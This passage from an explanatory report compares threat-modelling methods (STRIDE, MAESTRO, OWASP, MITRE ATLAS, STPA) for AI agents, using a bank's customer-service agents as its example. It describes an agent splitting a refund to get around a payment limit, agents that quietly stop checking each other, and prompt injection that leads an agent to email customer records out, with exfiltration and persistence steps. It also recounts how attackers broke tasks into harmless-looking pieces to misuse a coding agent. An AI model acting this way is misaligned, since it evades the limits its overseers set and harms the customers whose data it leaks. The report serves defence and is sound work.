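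STRIDE per element gives the team 75 questions: two for each outside party, six for each program, and three for each store and each flow. Most have quick answers, and the grid makes it easy to see which ones nobody has considered.

The team can find the leak in behaviour (b) by examining the outgoing email, a flow that crosses a trust boundary and may carry customer data. A beginner might think only of interception and propose encryption, which would not help because the outsider is the addressee. The per-interaction variant works better because the team has to consider who the recipient could be. A team can identify this threat and restrict the email tool's recipients without having heard of prompt injection. This is an advantage over the capability-first method, which relied on a catalog entry on injection.

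The three refunds of £200 in behaviour (a) are harder to find. The diagram shows two routes to the payment system, one through staff and one directly from the agent. Under elevation of privilege, the team considers whether the agent could use the direct route for a claim that staff should handle. The payment system rejects anything over £200, but this limit applies to each payment, not to each claim. A careful analyst might notice this, but the method doesn't require anyone to check, and the team could easily conclude that the limit prevents the agent from paying such a claim.

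Kohnfelder and Garg discussed something close to (a), though outside their six categories. Under "privilege misuse" and "rogue administrator" they described people who use legitimate access in ways that break the organisation's rules, often unintentionally. They thought software could do very little about a rogue administrator, and left the problem mainly to policies and procedures. An agent with permission to pay refunds is in much the same position as that administrator.

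STRIDE misses behaviour (c), in which the agents stop checking each other's work. The team would examine the messages between the agents for forgery, alteration and leaks, but would find none in (c). None of the six categories covers agents that stop performing a check still shown on the diagram.

### Why agents strain the method

The first difficulty is that an agent decides for itself which data goes where. SecureFlag, a company that sells security training, says in *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) that STRIDE works well when a team can map exactly how information moves. In an ordinary program, a developer can read the code and confirm that the text of an email never reaches the payment order. With an agent, it is safer to assume that any input may influence any output. The service agent has five inputs (email, web pages, records, corrections and its own notes)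 and six outputs, which makes 30 possible routes through one circle on the diagram. One route that few people would think to check carries customer records out in a search query.

The number of routes also grows quickly. Adding a tool that both supplies and accepts data would raise the total to 42. The security company Aikido notes that agentic applications combine tools, plugins and other agents at run time. When they do, nobody can draw all the routes beforehand.

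The second difficulty is that data can act as instructions, as it does in prompt injection. The bank's diagram shows a malicious email and an ordinary one as the same arrow. The important boundary is between what the agent should obey and what it should only read, but it lies inside the agent's circle, where a data flow diagram shows nothing. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. The team would then draw how the system combines its instructions, retrieved documents and memory into the text that the model receives.

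The third is that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Microsoft points out that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. It advises ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to decide the type of response. Ranking by impact suits unprecedented behaviour better than the likelihood thresholds in Singapore's ARC framework do.

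Microsoft's guidance also includes a question about the design that isn't part of STRIDE but would probably uncover (a). One thing a team should understand about its system is where human approval is required "and how it is enforced". A bank that had to write down how it enforced its £200 limit would be much more likely to notice that the payment system never adds up the refunds on a claim.

### Extensions of STRIDE, and MAESTRO

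*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but reinterprets them. Tampering includes contaminating the data a model learns from, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its rules. The modeller marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the data flows, applies the reinterpreted categories at each one, draws trees of possible attacks, and chooses safeguards by risk score. The team then checks the results with two tools, one that makes subtly altered inputs and one that sends known jailbreaks. Both tools simulate an attacker, so neither would reveal an agent that splits refunds on its own initiative. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* adapts STRIDE similarly, examining both conventional cyber threats and those specific to large language models (LLMs).

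*ASTRIDE* (2025) instead adds a category to STRIDE, an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents. Prompt injection clearly fits there, but again only as an attack.

Shostack (2026), STRIDE's best-known advocate, takes a third approach in *PHANTOM-B*, offering a separate mnemonic for the LLM parts of a system and leaving the rest to STRIDE. His colleague Adrienne Dandy reports, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, that engineers who spend an afternoon with an AI threat catalog keep finding threats they already know from STRIDE or can do nothing about. PHANTOM-B therefore omits whatever standard security work should catch, and fits on a wallet card.

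It differs from STRIDE in including categories that are not attacks. One is "anthropomorphization", which Shostack + Associates describe as treating a text generator as if it had a model of right and wrong. They warn that instructions of the form "don't do X" tend to backfire. Another is "non-explainability", which means that a model's account of its own mistake is a plausible story and not the actual reason. The first is a reason for the bank not to rely on telling its agent to respect the limit, and the second is a reason for the reviewing agent not to accept the service agent's explanations. Applying both would improve the bank's controls, but neither category describes (a) or (c). Shostack wanted a second mnemonic, which is good evidence that STRIDE's six categories are not enough for LLMs.

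MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, replaces the categories with layers. Its name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. The seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and each other. The modeller sorts the system's components into layers, goes through the threats listed for each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, and then assesses risks and plans safeguards. Huang compiled the lists by considering each layer in turn, not by a vote or a count of incidents.

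MAESTRO's main improvement is that it covers threats that cross layers. Behaviour (b) is one, because the hidden instruction arrives as data and does its damage through a tool. Behaviour (c) would belong in the agent ecosystem layer, but most of the threats listed there involve fake, compromised or manipulated agents.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE models emergent behaviour and agents' reasoning poorly, and applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a network. The criticism is fair, but the experiments do little to support it, because both threats they confirm fit categories that STRIDE has had since 1999. One is denial of service, by replaying traffic to overload the agent, and the other is tampering with a log that the agent uses as memory.

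### How OWASP chooses its entries

Many teams start from a published list instead of drawing a diagram, most often one from OWASP. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers models used as components of other software. The 2025 edition, which was based on practitioners' judgement, listed prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. Its other entries included poisoned training data, misinformation and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs.

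OWASP (2026) replaced that edition on 3 August 2026 and used incident data for the first time to help rank the entries. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the experts' judgment.

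The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the record. They also differed on prompt injection, which practitioners ranked first but which would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against injection that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be true, but the record cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk or if the databases filed injections under their consequences, such as leaked data.

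The vote and the record both supported a higher place for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes excessive agency mainly to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An unexpected or ambiguous output can lead to the damaging action, so the entry covers harm that involves no attacker. It still doesn't quite lead to (a), because the recommended remedy is to reduce the agent's tools and permissions, and the bank's agent has exactly the permissions the bank intended.

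For agents, OWASP has two further lists and a guide. The first list, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, appeared in February 2025. It starts from a reference architecture of an agent, with parts such as planning, memory and tools, so it is the most design-first of OWASP's lists. It began with 15 threats and now has 17, numbered T1 to T17, according to the vendor Fidelis Security. The 2025 multi-agent guide uses MAESTRO's layers to apply those threats to whole systems. One of its examples is an agent that reimburses expenses, which is similar to the bank's agent. The guide does not fully cover how agents affect one another.

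The second list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose current edition dates from December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as a way to distil the project's broader guidance into a practical format. It reports that more than 100 people contributed over a year of research and review, and that a board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute checked the result.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the entries as a response to real events and write that "These are not theoretical risks", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. The other four are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. For these, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives scenarios without naming a case. This weakens the claim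 that the entries respond to real events. It also suggests that the experts were willing to include threats before they had a well-known incident to cite, which makes the list more useful.

### What the ten agentic entries start from

The agentic Top 10 has no single starting point. The table sorts the entries by what comes first in the one-line definitions that Sotiropoulos gives:

| Entry | What the definition starts with | Starting point |
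|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Attackers who manipulate what the agent reads | Attacker |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent's use of legitimate tools | Capability |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Loosely limited and delegated permissions | Design element |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Third-party tools, prompts and models | Design element |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Writing and running code | Capability |
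| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Adversaries who plant false knowledge | Attacker |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Messages without encryption or authentication | Design element |
| 8. Cascading failures | A fault that spreads and does more harm | Harm |
| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | Attackers who exploit a user's trust | Attacker |
| 10. Rogue agents | Agents that deviate from their intended goals | Harm |

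Some of these placements are debatable. Memory poisoning could equally start from the memory, as it does in the summary in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The two entries under "harm" fit loosely, since both describe a dangerous state of the system. A strict harm-first list would begin with a loss, such as a customer losing money. Different choices would change the totals, but no reasonable sorting would put all ten in one group.

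The mixture has drawbacks. Entries overlap, so the leak in (b) is both a hijacked goal and a misused tool, and two teams may file it differently. The list also has no equivalent of STRIDE's grid, where an empty cell shows that a team forgot to consider, for example, tampering with the agents' notes. If OWASP's contributors overlooked a threat, nothing in the list reveals the omission.

The mixture works rather well for the bank, though. In Sotiropoulos's example for the first entry, which is almost exactly (b), a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. Under tool misuse, he mentions harmful sequences of actions that remain "in policy" and within the agent's permissions. A team that looked for such sequences in its refund tool would have a good chance of finding (a), even though his example involves an attacker. Microsoft's commentary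 is even closer to (a), since it describes a system that is "working as designed" while it takes steps a human would be unlikely to approve.

Behaviour (c) is still hard to match to an entry. *Cascading Failures*, by the security company Snyk, explains that cascading failures are about how a fault spreads, whatever its origin, but in (c) there may be no fault for months. The entry on rogue agents is a closer match. Snyk says that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable on its own and that the danger is in the pattern, which controls that check each action separately will miss. But a team reading that entry would look for an agent that has gone wrong, not for two that have become too trusting. The ninth entry covers excessive trust, but only people's trust in agents.

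### The case for starting from the design

Design-first work, like capability-first work, needs no history of attacks. Its particular advantage is a diagram that shows where data crosses a trust boundary. The bank's diagram showed an outgoing flow that could carry customer records across one, which was enough to justify a control. Dandy adds that the basic questions stay the same whether the system is a web application or a downloaded model, so a team does not have to learn a new method each time the technology changes.

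Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes about nine months of building threat models with customers, in which a consultant found insecure design issues in every engagement, "bar none". This is one person's experience with conventional software, and it shows that the method finds problems but not that it finds most of them. Controlled studies have found that STRIDE users overlook many threats.

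The most serious objection is that STRIDE's categories describe violations of a specified design. Infosecurity Magazine has raised this objection about AI, arguing that STRIDE assumes predictable software and treats threats as the loss of security properties. Reading a record counts as disclosure only if somebody has already decided who may read it. When the agent splits a refund, it breaks no written rule, so a STRIDE review would find no violation.

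STRIDE was never only about attackers. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources, and their examples include the accidental deletion of files. Including accidents does not address the split refund, though, because an accidental deletion still damages something the design was meant to protect, while the split refund leaves every file and payment record in order.

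A better reply is to extend the specification. Microsoft advises teams to set "never do" boundaries, and the bank could decide that its agent must never settle a claim above £200 without a member of staff. Splitting the refund would then be a violation, and elevation of privilege would cover it. This works whenever the organisation knows what it wants to prevent, even if it doesn't know how the agent might cause it. But the team is then starting from an unacceptable outcome, which is the harm-first approach.

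Others reply that a good design limits the damage from threats nobody listed. The 2026 LLM list advises building the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. OWASP (2026) has also taken over an Agent Control Standard, intended to extend its guidance to enforcement while agents are running. An email tool with restricted recipients supports this view, since it stops the leak whether the cause is an injection or an honest mistake. But the refund limit shows that such controls can fail. It also restricted what the agent could do, but it measured only single payments.

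Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that more controls of this kind are the answer. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would put the effort into noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes. At the bank, that could be a simple weekly report of the total refunded on each claim, which would show the £600 after the agent had paid it.

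## Starting from what attackers want

The bank's diagram has 14 flows, but a thief who wants customer records needs only one of them. In attacker-first threat modelling, the team decides who might want something from the system, works out the steps that person would take, and adds controls against those steps. Shostack doubted that people could reliably learn to think like attackers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes two catalogues of attacks, ATT&CK for ordinary computer systems and ATLAS for AI. They partly address this problem, because a beginner can look up what attackers have done before trying to imagine what they might do.

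### How MITRE builds ATT&CK

*MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, explains the catalogue's design and how others can build similar ones. MITRE defines a tactic as an attacker's immediate goal and a technique as how the attacker pursues it. For example, persistence is the tactic of keeping access to a network after breaking in, and one technique for it is to schedule a task that keeps restarting the attacker's program. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques, and a procedure is the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique. The main part of the catalogue, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

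Most entries in ATT&CK come from published reports of what intruders did. MITRE does not base entries on leaked or classified material. But organisations keep most incidents to themselves, so MITRE also considers circumstantial evidence that a technique is in use. It includes some techniques known only from red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to test it, because real attackers have copied such techniques before. ATT&CK therefore contains some informed guesses about what attackers will do next as well as a record of what they have done.

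The best argument for starting from attackers is that evidence about them helps a team decide which threats to address first. STRIDE gave the bank 75 questions but no basis for prioritising them. Different groups often use the same techniques, so a control against a common technique works against many groups, including some that the bank has never heard of. MITRE also argues that high-level models such as STRIDE are poor at showing attackers' individual actions and how one leads to another. A sequence of techniques gives defenders several points at which to notice or stop an attack, which the name of an outcome, such as "information disclosure", does not.

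Goals also last longer than methods. The bank cannot know which tools its agents will have in two years, but it can be confident that somebody will want its customers' data. MITRE expects its tactics to change little for this reason, though it has added some. ATT&CK originally focused on information theft. MITRE added a tactic called Impact in 2019, after ransomware and manipulated financial transactions showed that some attackers want to damage or alter data instead.

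MITRE warns against using ATT&CK as a checklist, partly because some techniques look exactly like ordinary work. Attackers run a standard Windows command to learn how a network is set up, but technicians run the same command when repairing a network, so an alert on every use would be useless. The bank would have the same problem with its service agent, since reading a customer's record is a step in stealing data and also part of the agent's job.

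### ATLAS and its agent techniques

ATLAS grew out of a project that MITRE began in 2020 with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. It has the same layout as ATT&CK and reuses 14 of its tactics, because intruders move through a company's network in much the same way whether they want a database or an AI model. It also adds two tactics. AI Model Access covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, from sending it questions to holding a full copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training an imitation of the model to practise on.

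In one ATLAS case study, Microsoft's red team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until the team could build a working copy. The team then found inputs that the copy handled badly and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

MITRE began adding agent techniques in bulk in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents and developed with the security company Zenity. They include finding out which tools an agent has, planting content in its memory, and getting data out by having the agent send it. MITRE also renamed an older entry from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name better fits a case like the bank's, where an attacker who controls the agent can use the email tool without compromising it.

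Zenity describes further entries added in 2026 for collecting passwords and keys through an agent's tools, leaving malicious content where one of those tools will fetch it, and destroying data through a tool. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that the February update added "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", in which the attacker offers a malicious tool and waits for others to install it.

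ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. According to CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release had about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so the totals have probably risen since. ATT&CK grew much more slowly, from the 216 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2025) to 227 a year later.

OpenSSF, whose Gemara scheme starts from capabilities, also hosts *SAF-MCP* (formerly SAFE-MCP), an attacker-first catalogue that adapts ATT&CK's method to attacks on agents that use MCP. The catalogue has over 80 techniques (OpenSSF, 2026). SourcePulse's *safe-mcp by SAFE-MCP* lists 81 techniques, each with advice on detection and mitigation, under 14 tactics. In one technique, the attacker contaminates the database from which an agent retrieves its memories.

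SAF-MCP lists eighty techniques for one protocol, while FINOS's generative AI catalog treats all tool use as a single capability with two threats. Part of the difference may come from how finely the SAF-MCP contributors divide similar attacks. Still, a bank that wants detailed advice about connecting tools to an agent will currently find more of it from people who study attacks than from people who describe products.

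### The leak as a chain of steps

To model behaviour (b), in which the service agent sends a customer's record to an outsider, the team chooses an attacker who wants to sell personal details. It then goes through ATLAS's tactics and considers how he would achieve each one at the bank. These are the tactics that produce a useful answer:

| Attacker's immediate goal | Step at the bank | What the bank could do |
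|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | He writes as a customer and realises from the reply that an agent answers email | Very little, since the bank wants strangers to write |
| Discovery | He asks the agent what it can look up and send | Keep details of its tools out of replies |
| AI attack staging | He tries hidden instructions on a similar model until one works | Nothing, because he does this elsewhere |
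| Execution | He emails the instruction, and the agent follows it | Filter incoming email, without relying on the filter |
| Collection | The agent opens a customer's record for him | Let the agent open only the record of the customer whose case it is handling |
| Exfiltration | The agent emails him the record | Allow only addresses on customers' files |
| Persistence | The agent saves the instruction in its notes, so later cases leak too | Inspect new notes before the agent reuses them |

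From discovery onwards, every step has a close match in ATLAS. The matches for discovery, collection, exfiltration and persistence were all added in September 2025, so a team that consulted it a month earlier would have had much less help.

The attacker-first method gives the fullest account of (b) so far. The collection step suggests a new control, which is to limit whose record the agent can open. The method also encourages the team to think about what the attacker would do next. If the bank restricts who the agent can email, he could still get the record by having the agent open a page on his own site, with the customer's details in the page's address, and reading them in the site's logs. A capability list or a diagram can include both routes, but as separate threats in separate places. Starting from the attacker's goal makes it obvious that closing one route may only send him to the other.

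### What knowing the goal adds

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's operators told the model they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

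Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as using stolen passwords to go further into a network.

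Anyone reviewing one of these tasks alone would have had little reason to refuse it, since security testers scan systems and check passwords every day. The tasks look more suspicious in sequence. The agents mapped a target's systems, collected passwords, used them to reach other machines, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. That last step has no purpose in a defensive test. ATT&CK's tactics name the stages of such a sequence, which helps an analyst recognise where it is heading.

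To do this, however, the analyst has to see enough of the sequence. The group had divided the work so that the model would lack the context, and each target could observe only what reached its own network. Anthropic could see activity across accounts, but it says that the attack's persistence eventually led to detection, after the campaign was under way. Its report describes the phases in order, but it was written later, when the investigators knew what the group wanted.

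Some statistical evidence also suggests that goals matter. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). Using AI for lateral movement, the tactic of spreading from one machine to others, was a better sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. However, the score partly measures potential impact, so attackers already inside a network may score higher almost by definition.

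### Behaviour without an attacker

Knowing the goal has the opposite effect on the three £200 refunds in behaviour (a). They look odd at first, but reasonable once the team learns that the agent was trying to pay a customer the £600 he may well be owed. A method that finds the bad intention behind harmless steps is therefore likely to clear this case.

The bank's fraud specialists might still come close to it. Criminals have long split cash deposits to stay below reporting thresholds, and a fraudster could do the same with refunds. MITRE also has a catalogue for this kind of attacker, the Fight Fraud Framework, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* introduces as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques. A team that began with a fraudster would probably list the possibility that a customer may split a large claim into several small ones.

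The method leads the bank to a threat similar to (a), and whether the resulting control also stops (a) is a matter of luck. A cap on the total refunded to each customer would stop it. A check for customers who file several claims in a short time would not, because in (a) the customer files one claim and the agent divides it.

The method does worse on behaviour (c), in which the two agents stop checking each other's work, because this habit develops without an attacker. The team would consider how someone might get a false refund past the reviewing agent, and would think of forged messages, injected instructions and perhaps a fraudster who submits honest claims for months before a false one. Unless the team treats the agents themselves as adversaries, the method doesn't prompt it to consider what happens to the checks when nobody is attacking.

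### Testing a control catalog against ATT&CK

Supporters of the attacker-first approach also criticize control catalogs. *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors* (Skoutaris, 2026) argues that security teams struggle to show which attacks their controls address and have no systematic way to state how much risk a control removes. The admission is notable because Skoutaris works for the Cloud Security Alliance and is writing about its own Cloud Controls Matrix. A control may be sensible, but if it wasn't designed with an attack in mind, it is hard to say what would go wrong without it.

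MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense remedied this with its January 2026 mapping of the matrix to ATT&CK. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes how analysts decided which controls were in scope, compared them with the mitigations and techniques in ATT&CK, and recorded each technique that a control helps to mitigate. For example, automated security testing of applications helps against up to 20 techniques and sub-techniques, including tampering with software that the application depends on. Defenders can also search from techniques to controls. A bank, for instance, can look up the techniques used by Pacu, a free tool for exploiting badly configured Amazon cloud accounts, and find controls against them.

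The announcement gives higher figures than the published data. Bergeron and Bah report more than 200 controls in scope, across 17 domains, and more than 900 mappings. The data from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense contain 792 mappings, and the totals for each domain add up to 57 controls in 13 domains. The matrix has 207 controls in 17 domains, according to Cloudaware's *Cloud Controls Matrix for Cloud Security* (2026), so the announcement probably counts every control the analysts considered. The published data link only a little over a quarter of those controls to any attack technique. The number of distinct techniques is well below 792, because several controls often address the same one.

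The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *The CSA CCM MAPPING SCOPE* entirely excludes the domains of audit, change control, governance and incident management. In the other domains, it excludes policies and procedures, physical protection, and controls that only monitor. It also excludes the techniques that attackers use before they gain access.

These exclusions make sense for a study of what blocks attackers, but an unmapped control can still be valuable. A weekly refund report only monitors, but it would reveal (a). Change control would show the bank that a developer had connected a new tool to its agent. A bank that cut every control not mapped to ATT&CK would lose some of those most likely to catch problems that have no attacker.

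The mapping also answers only part of Skoutaris's complaint. It shows which techniques a control should help against. To work out how much risk the control removes, a bank would also need to know how often attackers use those techniques and how often the control stops them. Some of the links are also weakly justified. The analysts gave the same two-sentence explanation for linking one authorisation control to at least 40 techniques and sub-techniques, from destroying data to creating new accounts. Even so, a weakly justified link is better than a control with no stated purpose.

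### The delay before an attack reaches the catalogue

Catalogues such as MITRE's help least when a technology is new, because MITRE can write an entry only after somebody has carried out the attack or shown that it works. MCP appeared in 2024, but ATLAS received its first large set of agent techniques only in September 2025. A bank that gave an agent access to its email between those dates would have found few entries to guide it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History* shows that new ATT&CK versions come out only about every six months.

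MITRE has shortened the delay by cataloguing attacks that no criminal has yet used. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) defines ATLAS as covering realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as real attacks. Since September 2025, the data have included a maturity level for techniques. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A bank can consider all three levels if it is cautious, or start with realized techniques if it has little time. The labels also keep the proof-of-concept entries from weakening the catalogue's main strength, its basis in evidence.

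ATLAS updates have also become faster. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and introduced a new type of rapid report on major incidents. Sundar (2026) describes an example of this faster work in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. MITRE's analysts mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for the techniques attackers depend on most.

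A bank can also attack its own system without waiting for an entry. Cunningham and Dotter describe scenarios and code for simulating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots. A red team at the bank could email the service agent hidden instructions and might find a method that nobody has published. If the team were asked to obtain £600 without involving staff, it might even find (a), because the agent would split the refund without being tricked.

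Faster updates may not be enough, however. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 malicious actions in their data to ATT&CK. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because its software let Claude link the techniques together and choose the next step without a person, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE's October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. An entry for autonomous attacks would give analysts a name for what the group did, but they could not use it to predict which other techniques an agent will combine, or in what order.

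## Starting from the harms to be prevented

In harm-first threat modelling, a team lists the outcomes it will not accept, such as money leaving a bank without authorisation, and works backwards to the conditions that could produce them. The bank can list these outcomes even if it cannot predict which techniques an agent will combine. The list is usually short, and it stays much the same when the bank changes its AI model, connects a new tool or faces a new kind of fraudster.

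The main method that starts from harms is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for complex systems that depend on software, and engineers use it for aircraft and self-driving cars. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI agents.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older kinds of hazard analysis, engineers estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that accidents also happen when every part works as designed. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When Washington state ferries carried the cars, the motion triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow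 trucks arrived.

The device and the ferries both worked, so studying either alone would not have revealed the problem. Behaviour (a), the £600 claim paid as three refunds of £200, is the same kind of accident, because the agent and the payment system both stay within their rules.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers set limits on how the whole system may behave and make sure that something enforces them, whatever might cause the system to break them. This method is attractive for AI agents mainly because nobody can list in advance all the means an agent might choose, and a rule about the outcome also covers means that nobody thought of. In STPA, analysts begin by writing down the kind of rule that the STRIDE review of (a) lacked.

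### From a loss to a constraint

In the first of STPA's four steps, the people with a stake in the system say what they are unwilling to lose. A loss can be a death or an injury, but also money, reputation or private information. The bank might list three losses:

- The bank pays more than was authorised.
- A customer's private information reaches someone with no right to it.
- A customer does not receive money that the bank owes him.

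The third is there partly to keep the first in check, because a bank could avoid every unauthorised payment by refusing all refunds.

The team then identifies hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas say that hazards should describe the whole system, without referring to any component or cause, and suggest keeping to about seven to ten. The rule about components changes how a team would describe the refund hazard. A team thinking about the payment system would write "the payment system pays a refund of more than £200 without approval", which the bank already prevents. A team describing the whole system has to consider the claim, so it would write "the bank has refunded more than £200 on a claim without a member of staff approving it".

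Finally, the team restates each hazard as a constraint. Here, total refunds per claim may not exceed £200 without human approval. The existing limit on each refund does not enforce this constraint, because the two payments are each within the limit but total £400. The team has found the flaw behind (a) before considering how the agent behaves, or even whether an agent or a clerk makes the payments.

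In practice, a team member in a hurry could still copy the existing limit into the hazard and wrongly conclude that there is no problem. The team has another chance to notice the mistake in two later steps.

### Commands, feedback and the split refund

The second step is to draw the control structure. It looks something like a data flow diagram, but its arrows show who has authority over what. Commands go down the page and feedback comes back up. Anyone or anything that gives commands is a controller, including a person, a program or an agent. (STPA's term for a command is "control action", which has nothing to do with a control in the sense of a safeguard.)

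Each controller acts on its own picture of what is happening, and accidents often begin when that picture is wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe how the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

In the bank's diagram, staff are at the top, the two agents are below them, and the payment system is at the bottom. Staff set the limits, the service agent orders refunds, and the reviewing agent sends corrections. The diagram shows that staff receive no feedback when refunds add up to more than £200, because each one is small enough to bypass them. They also receive no record of how often the reviewing agent makes corrections.

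In the third step, the team goes through each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the service agent's order to pay a refund, the result might look like this:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent never orders a refund that the bank owes |
| The controller gives it | The agent orders a refund that takes the total on a claim above £200 without staff approval |
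| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent orders a refund before checking the reviewing agent's correction |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because a refund order is a single act |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". The types cover every case, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can have the wrong timing or duration. However, a team may still miss dangerous situations within each type.

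Two of their instructions help with (a), though. Each entry must include the context that makes the command unsafe, which may include previous actions. For example, an order for £200 is acceptable as the first refund on a claim but not as the second. The team also may not leave out an unsafe command just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may be inadequate. This rules out the mistake, easy to make with STRIDE, of assuming that the £200 limit had already solved the problem.

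The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. The service agent might split the refund because its instructions are to settle claims and the only limit they include is on single payments. It might also pay twice because its notes on past payments are wrong.

The bank can deal with both causes if the payment system keeps a running total for each claim. The team then has to consider how that total could be wrong. If the service agent supplies the claim number, it could order three refunds under three different numbers without any total going above £200. The payment system therefore needs to take the number from a record that the agent cannot change.

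### Attackers as one cause among others

The leak in behaviour (b) is easier to find. From the second loss on its list, the team derives the constraint that a customer's record may go only to people entitled to see it. At the third step it identifies the unsafe command, which is to email a record to an address that isn't on the customer's file. The team doesn't consider an attacker until the fourth step, when it looks for possible reasons for the email. One is a hidden instruction and another is a mix-up between two customers with similar names, and restricting recipients deals with both.

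Young and Leveson presented a security version of the method, STPA-Sec, in 2013. The handbook treats security as a small addition to the basic method. When writing loss scenarios, the team also considers how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read the commands and feedback.

Starting from harms takes little work, but it gives less detail than starting from the attacker. STPA has no step for examining what an attacker does after a control blocks them, such as switching from email to a web address.

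The control structure can also omit routes that matter only for security. SINTEF (2019), a Norwegian research institute, found more security risks by combining STPA with several kinds of security threat modelling. Data flow diagrams fitted best with STPA because they include connections that play no direct part in controlling the system, such as a 4G link. The bank's web search doesn't issue commands either, so the control structure might omit it, along with the possible leak through search queries.

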